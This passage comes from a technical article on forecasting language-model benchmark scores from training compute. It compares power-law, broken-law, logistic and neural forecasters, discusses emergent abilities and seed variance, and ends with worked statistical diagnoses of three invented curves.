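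The constants of the broken law also need cautious reading. In the fits to all the runs, all twelve breaks lie above the largest run, so none marks an observed change. The transitions are so gradual that they still bend the curve within the data. Extending these curves can give absurd results. The GSM8K curve passes 100% at about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, five times the compute of the largest run, and approaches a limit of 152%. The ARC-Challenge curve levels off at 59%, although Llama3-8B already scores 60% in the cloze format.

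### The comparison with two-stage fits

Krajewski and colleagues also forecast accuracy in two stages, predicting the log-probability of the correct answer from compute, then accuracy from that log-probability. The average errors were 4.4 points with a straight line in the second stage and 4.7 with a logistic curve, compared with 1.5 for the direct power law and 2.0 for the broken law. These averages match the results for only five multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so the comparison doesn't cover written answers.

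They explain the gap by errors that compound from one stage to the next. They add that the two-stage fits often matched the training data better, but the average match was worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.97 for the two-stage fits against 0.99 for both direct formulas. A poor second-stage curve could therefore be part of the problem. The NeuNeu experiments from the second section also suggest this, since logistic curves did worse there than NeuNeu even when given the true loss.

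A direct fit from compute also needs a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. To relax this, Krajewski and colleagues borrowed the form of the loss formula:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The formula was fitted without the runs above $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs or those with the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter, and it predicted these excluded runs with an average error of 1.8 points. A similar formula for HumanEval, with the number of attempts $k$ as a second variable, had an error of 2.8 points.

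The abstract that Krajewski and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 still gives the model sizes, the amount of text and the 6.7-fold extrapolation, but no longer mentions the comparison with two-stage fits. I would treat the direct formula's low errors as well supported for this recipe, and its advantage over two-stage fits as unsettled.

### How this fits with the census

In the census, Lourie and colleagues found predictable scaling on only 39% of 46 tasks, whereas a two-constant formula here works reasonably well on all twelve. The second section gave two reasons for the difference: a more uniform recipe and popular benchmarks. A third is that low-scoring runs were excluded here.

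Krajewski and colleagues fitted the power law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This removes the flat part of every curve, so the formula describes only scores that are already rising, and it cannot be tested on when a rise will start. On hard tasks, the curves for the small models in the census were almost entirely flat.

The twelve benchmarks also leave out BoolQ, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the three tasks whose curves changed shape between the census and DataDecide, although MMLU appears elsewhere in the paper. Krajewski and colleagues show how much the data mixture matters by training a second set of models on C4 alone. These models' scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and only eight benchmarks rose more than 10 points above it. The formula fitted those eight well, but the change of corpus had flattened the other curves.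 This agrees with the warning by Lourie and colleagues that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change how a task scales.

A forecaster can expect a fairly regular curve on a standard benchmark if the recipe is fixed and scores have risen above chance. The 39% figure is closer to what happens when those conditions aren't met.

### Floors, ceilings and excluded runs

Before fitting, a forecaster has to decide which constants to fix. The floor is easy to measure with tiny models and is usually best fixed at the measured value. Krajewski and colleagues measured floors of 29.2% for ARC-Easy and 30.4% for SciQ, well above the nominal 25%. A raw score of 35% on ARC-Easy becomes a chance-corrected 13% with the nominal floor but 8% with the measured one, a difference large enough to change the slope of the whole lower part of the curve.

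The ceiling is harder, because models may be nowhere near it. Krajewski and colleagues tried leaving it free by adding a constant to the power law:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

The score then levels off at $e^{-E}$. On seven benchmarks the fitted ceiling stayed at 1. It was 0.90 for PIQA, 0.91 for HellaSwag and 0.95 for LAMBADA, which are believable values for tests with some faulty questions. For WinoGrande and WebQS it was 0.78 and 0.51, which the researchers thought unlikely, since the models in the fit scored far below perfect. When the scores have not started to level off, different ceilings can fit the same points. It is then safer to fix the ceiling at 1, or slightly lower if people have measured the share of wrong labels, and to report how the forecast changes with other values.

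A formula that takes the logarithm of accuracy above chance can't use scores at or below chance, so it makes sense to drop runs near chance. But choosing which runs to drop by their measured scores introduces a bias. Suppose a model's true score is 4 points above chance and the noise is 1.5 points. The model clears a 5-point cutoff about one time in four, and its measured score in those cases averages 5.9 points above chance. The small models that remain therefore look better than they are, which makes the curve too shallow. A forecaster can avoid this by setting the cutoff in compute instead, at the point where the average of repeated runs rises above chance.

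### Weights and outliers

A fit also needs a rule for how much each point counts. Least squares on the accuracies treats an error of 1 point alike everywhere. It is tempting to plot $\ln(-\ln Q)$ instead and draw a straight line, but this changes the weights. A small amount of noise $\sigma$ in $Q$ becomes noise of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{-Q \ln Q}$$

on the new axis. With $\sigma = 0.02$, this is 0.05 at a score of 37%, 0.13 at 5% and 0.41 at 95%. A model at 95% should then get less than a fiftieth of the weight of one at 37%. An unweighted line gives them equal weight, and a single lucky score near the ceiling can tilt it. The simplest remedy is to use the transformed plot for looking and to fit the accuracies themselves, weighting each by one over its noise variance.

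Squared errors also give a lot of influence to outliers. A point 10 units from the curve counts as much as 100 points that are 1 unit away. The Huber loss reduces this by switching from squares to a straight line at a threshold $\delta$:

$$H(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|r| - \delta/2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the formula in parameters and tokens, Krajewski and colleagues set the Huber loss threshold $\delta$ to 0.001. The average training error was 0.9 points, or 0.009, so nearly every residual was above the threshold and the fit mostly minimized absolute errors. This limits the influence of a failed run. But the fit may also discount the largest model, whose departure from the curve could be the first sign of a plateau. If squared and Huber losses give different answers, a forecaster should look at the points responsible before choosing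 between them.

### How many constants the data can support

Every extra constant makes an extrapolation less stable. Polynomials in log compute show this well because their forecast error has an exact formula. Suppose five models are evenly spaced over a 100-fold range of compute, each score has 1.5 points of noise, and the target has ten times the compute of the largest model.

| Curve | Constants | Standard error of the forecast |
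|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2.0 points |
| Parabola | 3 | 6.0 points |
| Cubic | 4 | 21 points |

These errors come from noise alone, so they apply even if the curve has the right shape. A sigmoid with fixed limits is steadier than a polynomial because it cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, but much of that advantage is lost if both limits are fitted to the data. With five models, a four-constant logistic curve leaves only one degree of freedom to test the fit, and a six-constant broken law has no unique fit.

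Another option is to keep the formula simple and fit it to only some of the questions. Xu et al. (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, sort questions into clusters and fit a scaling law to the clusters that scale predictably. They then convert the forecast for this subset into one for the full test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%. The check on a model outside the fit is essential because luck can influence which questions look predictable, as with the sorted questions in the previous section.

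### Choosing between formulas

The residuals are the first thing to check. If a straight line is fitted to the lower half of a sigmoid, the scores lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. On the upper half, the pattern reverses. Suppose twelve models in order of compute give three positive residuals, then six negative, then three positive. If the signs were in random order, so few sign changes would occur only about 1% of the time, so the formula probably has the wrong shape, even if $R^2$ is 0.98.

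A more flexible formula will almost always have smaller residuals, so a fair comparison has to charge for its constants. One common charge is the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples:

$$m \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{m} + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{m - K - 1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and $K$ is the number of fitted constants plus one for the noise level. The formula with the lower value is preferred. With 12 models, a broken power law is preferred to a two-constant curve only if its RSS is at most about a sixteenth as large. With 40 models, about three quarters as large is enough.

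This criterion rewards a good description of the data in hand, which is not the same as a good forecast. On the five benchmarks in Krajewski and colleagues' two-stage comparison, the typical residual within the fitted range was 0.7 points for the broken law and 1.1 for the power law. That is a 60% cut in the sum of squares, so with 40 runs the criterion would favor the broken law. But the power law forecast the larger runs better, with an error of 1.5 points instead of 2.0. (The exclusion of scores near chance may have applied only to the power law, in which case the residuals are not strictly comparable.)

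The held-out test, which fits each formula to the smaller models and checks it on larger ones, therefore matters most for forecasting. A test that leaves out models at random is much easier to pass, because most of the omitted models fall between fitted models. The gap between the fitted and held-out models should also be similar to the gap in the actual forecast, since success over a 6.7-fold gap doesn't establish that a formula works over a 100-fold gap.

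A forecast can succeed by luck at a single cutoff, so it helps to repeat the test with several. Krajewski and colleagues moved the cutoff from $6 \times 10^{19}$ to $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs and counted a forecast as successful if its average relative error was below 10%. The power law was the most reliable, closely followed by the broken law, while the two-stage fits needed larger models before they succeeded consistently. Forecasts were fragile below a compute threshold that varied by benchmark. However, the 10% standard is lenient for benchmarks that rise slowly. On ARC-Easy, a forecast of no change from $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs onwards would pass.

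Every formula should have to beat two simple forecasts, one that assumes no change and one that extends a straight line through the last few models. If a forecaster tries many formulas on the same held-out models and keeps the best, that formula's error will look too small. The forecaster should therefore set aside one or two of the largest models until the choice is final.

### Two formulas that fit equally well

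Sometimes the data are not enough to choose between a power law and a sigmoid. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries problems and is updated to make its successful answers more likely. The paper's compute axis shows the hours of processor time used in this stage, excluding pretraining.

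One study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. It fitted a straight line in log compute and a logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling to the scores from the first 200 training steps. Both fits had an average $R^2$ above 0.99, and the curves were often nearly indistinguishable.

Both runs then continued to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute used in the fit. The model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely than the logistic curve. The model trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the straight line overpredicted its scores by a growing margin. The logistic curve was better for its average score and for several benchmarks, including two in mathematics and one in planning. A modest change in the training data therefore changed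 which formula predicted the scores better.

Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both formulas are good local approximations to the same learning process in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. A straight line through the 30% and 70% points of the logistic curve with $s = 2$ illustrates the difficulty, because between those points it is never more than half a point from the curve. At twice the compute of the upper point, the logistic curve gives 81% and the line 84%. At ten times the compute, they give 95% and 117%.

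Extra seeds at middle scales would do little to distinguish a power law from a sigmoid when both fit the data. A larger model would help more, because the two formulas' predictions diverge further from each other at larger scales. Until one exists, the forecast should be the range between those predictions, which may be narrow enough to be useful over a twofold extrapolation. Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning, where individual benchmarks fluctuated more during training.

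### Forecasting without a formula

NeuNeu, the 19.5-million-parameter neural network that Hu and colleagues built to predict accuracy, does not require choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 DataDecide pretraining runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 corpora and were each tested on 66 tasks. The training curves had random gaps, and the network learned to predict later scores from earlier ones.

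Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. When Hu and colleagues left 13 of the 66 tasks out of its training, its error on those tasks was still lower than that of logistic curves fitted to them. Given the first fifth of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves.

Hu and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, the broken power law, from loss to accuracy, again supplying the true loss, but it did not close the gap. It beat the logistic curve on four of the ten standard tasks and did worse on the other six. On BoolQ, it had the lowest error of all the methods, slightly below NeuNeu's.

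Much of NeuNeu's advantage depends on the early accuracies from the run it is forecasting, which the logistic curve does not receive. Across all tasks, a version of NeuNeu given early accuracies but no loss information got about 90% of the improvement. But an existing network that predicts learning curves of all kinds also received early accuracies and did only about as well as the logistic curves, so training on language models specifically made a large difference.

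Because of this requirement, NeuNeu cannot forecast a run that has not started, which is the main purpose of a model ladder. It can help a developer decide whether to continue a run that has used a fifth of its compute. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks scored by accuracy, and they caution that written answers may behave differently.

NeuNeu gives a range with each forecast. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no intervals, which they leave to future work.

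Unlike a fitted logistic, NeuNeu doesn't explain the curve. A logistic has a midpoint and a ceiling that people can compare across tasks, check against the share of wrong labels or reject as absurd. On ARC-Easy, the logistic forecasts were too high for a 150-million-parameter model and too low for a one-billion-parameter model, which suggests that loss alone misses something related to model size. NeuNeu's forecasts were closer for both models, but its 19.5 million parameters give no comparable clue about the cause. Hu and colleagues hope that studying what the network has learned will lead to better formulas.

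## Telling a steep smooth rise from a sudden jump

The formulas in the previous section assume that one smooth curve covers the whole range of compute. That assumption comes into doubt when a score climbs from chance to 70% between two neighboring models. The score may be a continuous function of scale that happens to be steep, in which case a model of intermediate size would score somewhere in between. Or there may be a structural break, a scale $x_b$ at which the curve itself changes:

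$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x < x_b \\ h(x) & \text{if } x \ge x_b \end{cases}$$

Scores from models below $x_b$ then give no information about $h$. The break is a jump if the score is discontinuous at $x_b$, and a kink if the score is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. Extrapolation fails in both cases, but only a jump leaves a gap in the scores.

### The emergence claim

The debate goes back to 2022, when Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They compared the rise in performance beyond a critical scale to a phase transition in physics. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even when trained with about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and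 suggested changes to each. Google's PaLM later beat chance without either change, using $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs.

This definition fits a steep smooth curve as well as a break. The next smaller PaLM model used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, so the rise could have happened anywhere within a roughly ninefold range of compute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo list sparse sampling of large models as one reason smooth curves look sharp. Among their own four GPT-3 models, the largest is 26 times the size of the next. They also warn that some findings could be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families, which gives nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, and noise alone could produce some.

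The critical scale also depends on the training recipe. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, with more than twice as many parameters, did not.

### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues removed much of this variation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three longest runs, which used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss had similar scores.

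On eight tasks, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. That value applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Another 28 runs, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on the same four tasks. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

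Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The takeoff remained at the same loss. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge.

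Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks where the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used Brier scores. If the published scores were divided by the number of options, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the task, and only the largest model did better. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then reflect less extreme guesses. This objection depends on that assumption about scaling, and it does not apply to the arithmetic experiments.

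Scoring can create a jump, as exact match did for arithmetic. But on MMLU, a flat stretch and a takeoff remain even without a hard threshold in the score, and Snell and colleagues found the same with a probability-based score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

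However, scores in the Du experiments climbed gradually after the threshold, which suggests at most a kink in the curve, not a jump. A sigmoid whose lower part is hidden by noise would look much the same. The check with continuous metrics also covered only the two exams, so exact-answer scoring could still explain the flat stretch on GSM8K.

### Two outcomes from one recipe

Both sides usually plot one training run per scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many at each scale for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026), and they argue that a sudden jump can come from a gradual change in the odds that a run succeeds.

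| Task | What they varied | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits | Depth or width | 200 |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on at most 30 | Depth or width | 250 |
| MMLU, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | Model size, share of MMLU questions in the training data | 80 (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model) |
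| Turning English statements into questions | Depth, mix of sentence types | 80 |

In the addition experiment, width meant the number of attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on. At the smallest sizes, no run could add the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at two heads or three layers, and at many sizes the scores then split into a high and a low cluster. As models grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common score stayed low and then jumped. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen that jump and overestimated the minimum size needed for the skill.

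On the counting task, average accuracy also fell and then recovered as width increased, because the share of successful runs did the same. Among runs scoring above 50%, the average improved throughout. Some of the U-shaped curves described earlier could have the same cause.

Two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored addition with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so exact-match scoring had not created them. On MMLU they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The loss on the answers had more than one peak ($p < 0.001$), while the training loss had only one. The training loss would therefore give little warning that a run had failed.

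In their MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues avoided pretraining from scratch by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of existing models, then training them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while the larger one consistently scored around or above 25%. A score near 0% is far below guessing and means the model failed to answer in the required format. The usual scoring would hide that failure because it compares only the listed options.

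In the question task, the training examples fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models scored around 70% on new sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so adding layers made each run more consistent but increased the differences between runs.

The models with two-peaked results are small or partly retrained. Madaan and colleagues fully trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, and scores typically varied by about 2 points or less between seeds. Two-peaked results are well documented in controlled settings, but nobody has shown how common they are on standard benchmarks at ordinary scales.

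### What one seed per scale would show

Suppose every run scores either 25% or 75%, and the share $p$ of runs that score 75% rises from 10% to 90% over five scales. The average score is $25 + 50p$, and the standard deviation between runs is $50\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Scale | Share of successes | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 15 points |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 23 points |
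| 3 | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 23 points |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 15 points |

The average score climbs smoothly from 30% to 70%, although no run scores between 25% and 75%. With one seed per scale, the same process can get three different labels, because the curve shows a single clean jump 57% of the time, drops at least once and looks noisy 41% of the time, and is flat the other 2%.

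A useful forecast for the fifth scale would give a 90% chance of a 75% score and a 10% chance of a 25% score, since no model will score the average of 70%.

### Why a skill might arrive suddenly

One explanation is that a task needs several skills at once. Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn discrete skills, called quanta, and that larger models learn more of them. If a task needs five independent skills, and a model's chance of having each one rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of having all five rises from 3% to 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match, but the missing parts are skills inside the model, so partial credit for answers may not reveal them.

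Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size and checkpoints saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints, at a different point for each seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten seeds at 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

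This links sudden learning within a run to the two clusters across runs. If $T$ is the step at which a run acquires a skill, the share of successful runs at the end of training is

$$p = P(T \le T_{\text{end}})$$

When larger models learn earlier on average, $p$ rises gradually with size even though each run changes abruptly.

To find the cause of the jump, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the checkpoint just after it into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 selected heads recovered most of the gain. No single head was enough; for the repeated sequence, one head had to find the previous token and another had to copy. A change of scoring cannot explain this result, because the intervention changed what the model predicted.

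They then built artificial tasks with known attention patterns. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and the loss fell in steps as the model learned which bits mattered. Steering the attention towards the right bits removed the long plateaus. In another task, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the input state had 512 cells, but learned immediately with similar steering. All the language models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary, so the explanation may not extend to exams or mathematics.

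Some thresholds follow from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. This is a real threshold in depth, but it does not show that any particular benchmark has one.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training, including word length and vocabulary. A quirk of one score is unlikely to explain jumps that coincide. Berti and colleagues go further and want evidence of an internal mechanism before calling an ability emergent, because an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

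### Five checks, in order

**Testing more scales near the rise helps tell a steep curve from a jump.** A logistic curve with steepness $s$ climbs from 10% to 90% as compute grows by a factor of $10^{4.4/s}$. At $s = 10$, that factor is only 2.8, so models spaced tenfold apart in compute can miss the climb entirely. The table compares this curve with a true jump at the midpoint.

| Compute relative to midpoint | Steep logistic curve | Jump |
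|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 81% | 100% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% |

The curves cannot be told apart using only the outer two models, but they are easy to tell apart using the inner two. If the inner models also show a jump, the rise could still be smooth over a narrower range, so anyone claiming a sudden jump should state the spacing of the models.

**Several training seeds are needed.** An intermediate score from one extra model is not enough, because averaging a cluster of successful runs with a cluster of failed ones also gives an intermediate score. Where half the runs succeed, five seeds have a 94% chance of including both outcomes. Where only 10% succeed, the chance is 41%, and reaching 90% takes 22 seeds. The extra seeds are therefore most useful near the middle of the rise. Resetting and retraining the last layers, as Zhao and colleagues did, takes less compute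 than full repeats, but the spread of scores may differ.

**Plotting a continuous score.** The plot should include the expected score from guessing, such as 0.75 for the Brier score with four options. It also helps to plot the log-probability of the correct answer, because even a continuous score can make steady progress look abrupt. If a probability goes from 0.001 to 0.004, 0.016, 0.064 and 0.256, its logarithm rises in equal steps, but three quarters of the gain in probability comes in the last step.

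Plotting each question separately helps distinguish a steep smooth rise from a sudden jump. If the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one rises gradually on each question, the total is steep because many questions flip from wrong to right at similar scales. If many margins jump at the same scale, a shared missing skill or a format problem is more likely. Rerunning the test in another format helps tell these two apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats an emergence claim as stronger if it survives changes to the scoring method, question group and prompt, as well as a check of the mechanism.

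To test for a break, the forecaster fits the scores with a smooth curve and with one that has a break, such as a line that is flat up to $x_b$ and rises after it. Choosing the best $x_b$ will improve the fit somewhat by luck, so the usual significance thresholds are too lenient. It is safer to generate 1,000 artificial sets of scores from the fitted smooth curve, with the measured noise, and fit both curves to each set. The break has support if it improves the fit to the real scores more than it improves the fit to 95% of the artificial sets.

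BIG-bench's breakthroughness score cannot replace this test, because adding smaller models can change it even when the climb stays the same. Breakthroughness is the range of the models' scores divided by the square root of the median squared change between neighboring models. It is 3.9 for scores of 25, 25.5, 25, 60 and 80. Adding two smaller models that score 25 and 25.5 raises it to 110.

| Check | Favors a steep smooth rise | Favors two outcomes with changing odds | Favors a structural break |
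|---|---|---|---|
| More scales | Intermediate scores | High and low scores in mixed order | Low scores up to one scale, then a leap or a new slope |
| Several seeds | One cluster, moving up | Two clusters, with shares that shift | One cluster that leaps or turns at the same scale for all seeds |
| Continuous score | Steady gains before accuracy rises | Two clusters remain | Stays at the guessing level, then changes at the same scale |
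| Separate questions | Gradual margins with similar flip points | Many questions fail together in some runs | Many margins change at the same scale |
| Break test | Smooth curve fits to within the noise | Scatter too large for either curve | Break beats the simulated threshold |

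## Three example curves diagnosed step by step

The three tasks in this section are invented. Each is a multiple-choice test with four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. A forecaster has trained five models with what should be the same recipe, using $10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs. Across many repeated runs, a score's standard deviation was 1.5 points. In the table, $x$ is the number of tenfold steps above $10^{18}$ FLOPs, and the scores are raw accuracies in percent.

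| $x$ | Compute (FLOPs) | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{18}$ | 25.5 | 27 | 25 |
| 1 | $10^{19}$ | 24 | 41 | 25.5 |
| 2 | $10^{20}$ | 26 | 39 | 27 |
| 3 | $10^{21}$ | 25 | 55 | 44 |
| 4 | $10^{22}$ | 26.5 | 53 | 79 |

For every task, the forecaster first fits a straight line and looks at how far each score falls from it. The average of $x$ is 2, and the squared distances from it add up to $4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10$. To get the slope, the forecaster multiplies each score by its value of $x - 2$, adds up the products and divides by 10.

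### Task A: no visible trend

| $x$ | Score | $x - 2$ | Product | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | −2 | −51 | 24.8 | +0.7 |
| 1 | 24 | −1 | −24 | 25.1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 25.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 25.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 2 | 53 | 26.0 | +0.5 |
| Sum | 127 | 0 | 3 | 127 | 0 |

The slope is $3/10 = 0.3$ points per tenfold increase in compute. Its standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{10} = 0.47$, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.2. Even at the upper end, the score would gain less than 5 points over the ten-thousandfold range, so the data rule out a large linear trend within that range.

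The multiplier here is 1.96 because the forecaster measured the noise separately. The noise is usually unknown, according to course notes from Queen Mary University of London, and has to be estimated from the residuals. This raises the multiplier for five models to 3.18. In *Inferential Statistics for b and r*, Lane works through such a case with five evenly spaced points.

That method gives almost the same answer for Task A. The squared residuals add up to 2.8, so the estimated noise is $\sqrt{2.8/3} = 0.97$ points, and the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.3. The agreement is partly luck, because the residuals happen to be smaller than expected from the measured noise, which offsets the larger multiplier.

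Nothing so far explains why the curve is flat, so the next step is to run a much stronger published model on the same questions.

### Task B: a rise with too much scatter

| $x$ | Score | Fitted line | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 29.8 | −2.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 41 | 36.4 | +4.6 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 39 | 43.0 | −4.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 55 | 49.6 | +5.4 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2 | −3.2 | 10.2 |

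The slope is 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The squared residuals add up to 84.4, so the residual scatter is $\sqrt{84.4/3} = 5.3$ points, or 3.5 times the measured noise. The residual ratio $R$ from the section on noise is 12.5. With three degrees of freedom, measurement noise alone would give a ratio above 3.1 only about one time in forty.

The measured noise is therefore the wrong figure for judging this slope, because it would give an interval of 5.7 to 7.5, which is far too narrow when the scores lie 3 to 5 points off the line. With the residual scatter instead, the standard error is $5.3/\sqrt{10} = 1.7$ and the slope is 3.9 standard errors from zero. That exceeds the critical value of 3.18, so the rise is statistically significant, but the interval widens to 1.3 to 11.9. Task B is noisy. It has a real upward trend, but these scores don't measure its slope precisely.

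More models of the same kind would improve the slope estimate, but the forecast for a single model would remain imprecise. The line predicts 63% at $10^{23}$ FLOPs, with a 95% interval from 38% to 87%. Even if the line were known exactly, new models would scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the interval would still be about 10 points either way. It is therefore better to look for the source of the scatter before adding models.

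The residuals are positive for the models at $10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOPs and negative for the other three. Two parallel lines with a slope of 6.6, one for each group and 8.3 points apart, fit all five scores to within 0.7 points. The plot would look like this if the two groups differed in their training data, tuning or tokens per parameter. But three minus signs and two plus signs in random order would alternate throughout about one time in ten, and it is fairly easy to find a good fit by grouping the points after seeing the residuals.

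A staircase also fits the five scores, but they are too few to test it. The scores of 41 and 39 are within noise of each other, and so are 55 and 53, so the curve could have steps at about 27%, 40% and 54%. A staircase with three heights and two break points has five adjustable constants, as many as there are scores.

The forecaster can confirm or rule out the first explanation from the training records, without any new runs. If the records show a real difference between the two groups, the forecaster should fit the groups separately or retrain one of them. If they don't, the next step is to plot the scores against loss, where uneven tuning mostly moves a model along the curve instead of off it.

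Three more runs each at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs would also help, because the score fell between those two scales. They would take $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, about 3% of the largest model's compute. If the repeats vary by around 5 points, the original noise estimate was too low for these models. If they stay within 1.5 points of the first scores, the drop is reproducible and must come from the recipe or the task. Averaging the last few checkpoints, as Heineman and colleagues did, takes even less compute, but it reduces only the noise between checkpoints.

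### Task C: flat, then steep

The next table compares a straight line with a logistic curve from 25% to 100%, with steepness 2.03 and midpoint $x = 3.53$.

| $x$ | Score | Line | Residual | Logistic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 14.8 | +10.2 | 25.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 27.5 | −2.0 | 25.4 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 27 | 40.1 | −13.1 | 28.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 44 | 52.8 | −8.8 | 44.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 79 | 65.4 | +13.6 | 79.1 | −0.1 |

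The fitted line rises by 12.65 points per tenfold increase, but its residual scatter is 13.4 points, so the slope is only 3.0 standard errors from zero, short of the 3.18 needed for significance. The slope test alone would show no significant trend, even though the score climbed from 25% to 79%. The test assumes a linear relationship, and this one is clearly not linear.

The residuals show this, as they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the usual sign of a curve that bends upwards. Lourie and colleagues advise every investigator to check a scaling law with plots and regression diagnostics, and Task C shows how much can be missed by relying on a single test statistic.

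The logistic curve fits every score to within 1.2 points, and noise can explain the remaining errors. Its steepness is almost the same as in the first section's example. The curve climbs from a tenth to nine tenths of its height over about a 150-fold increase in compute, so the rise is more gradual than it looks in the table. The score of 44% at $10^{21}$ FLOPs is also evidence against a single jump from chance to 79%, but ruling out a mixture of successful and failed runs would require repeated seeds.

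Even with all five scores, the ceiling remains uncertain. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% can pass through the last two scores and miss the others by at most 1.7 points. It predicts 80% at $10^{23}$ FLOPs, whereas the curve in the table predicts 96%. Choosing a Gompertz curve instead of a logistic one changes the prediction much less. A Gompertz curve through the last two scores, with the same limits as the curve in the table (25% and 100%), predicts 94%.

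### Task C with three models

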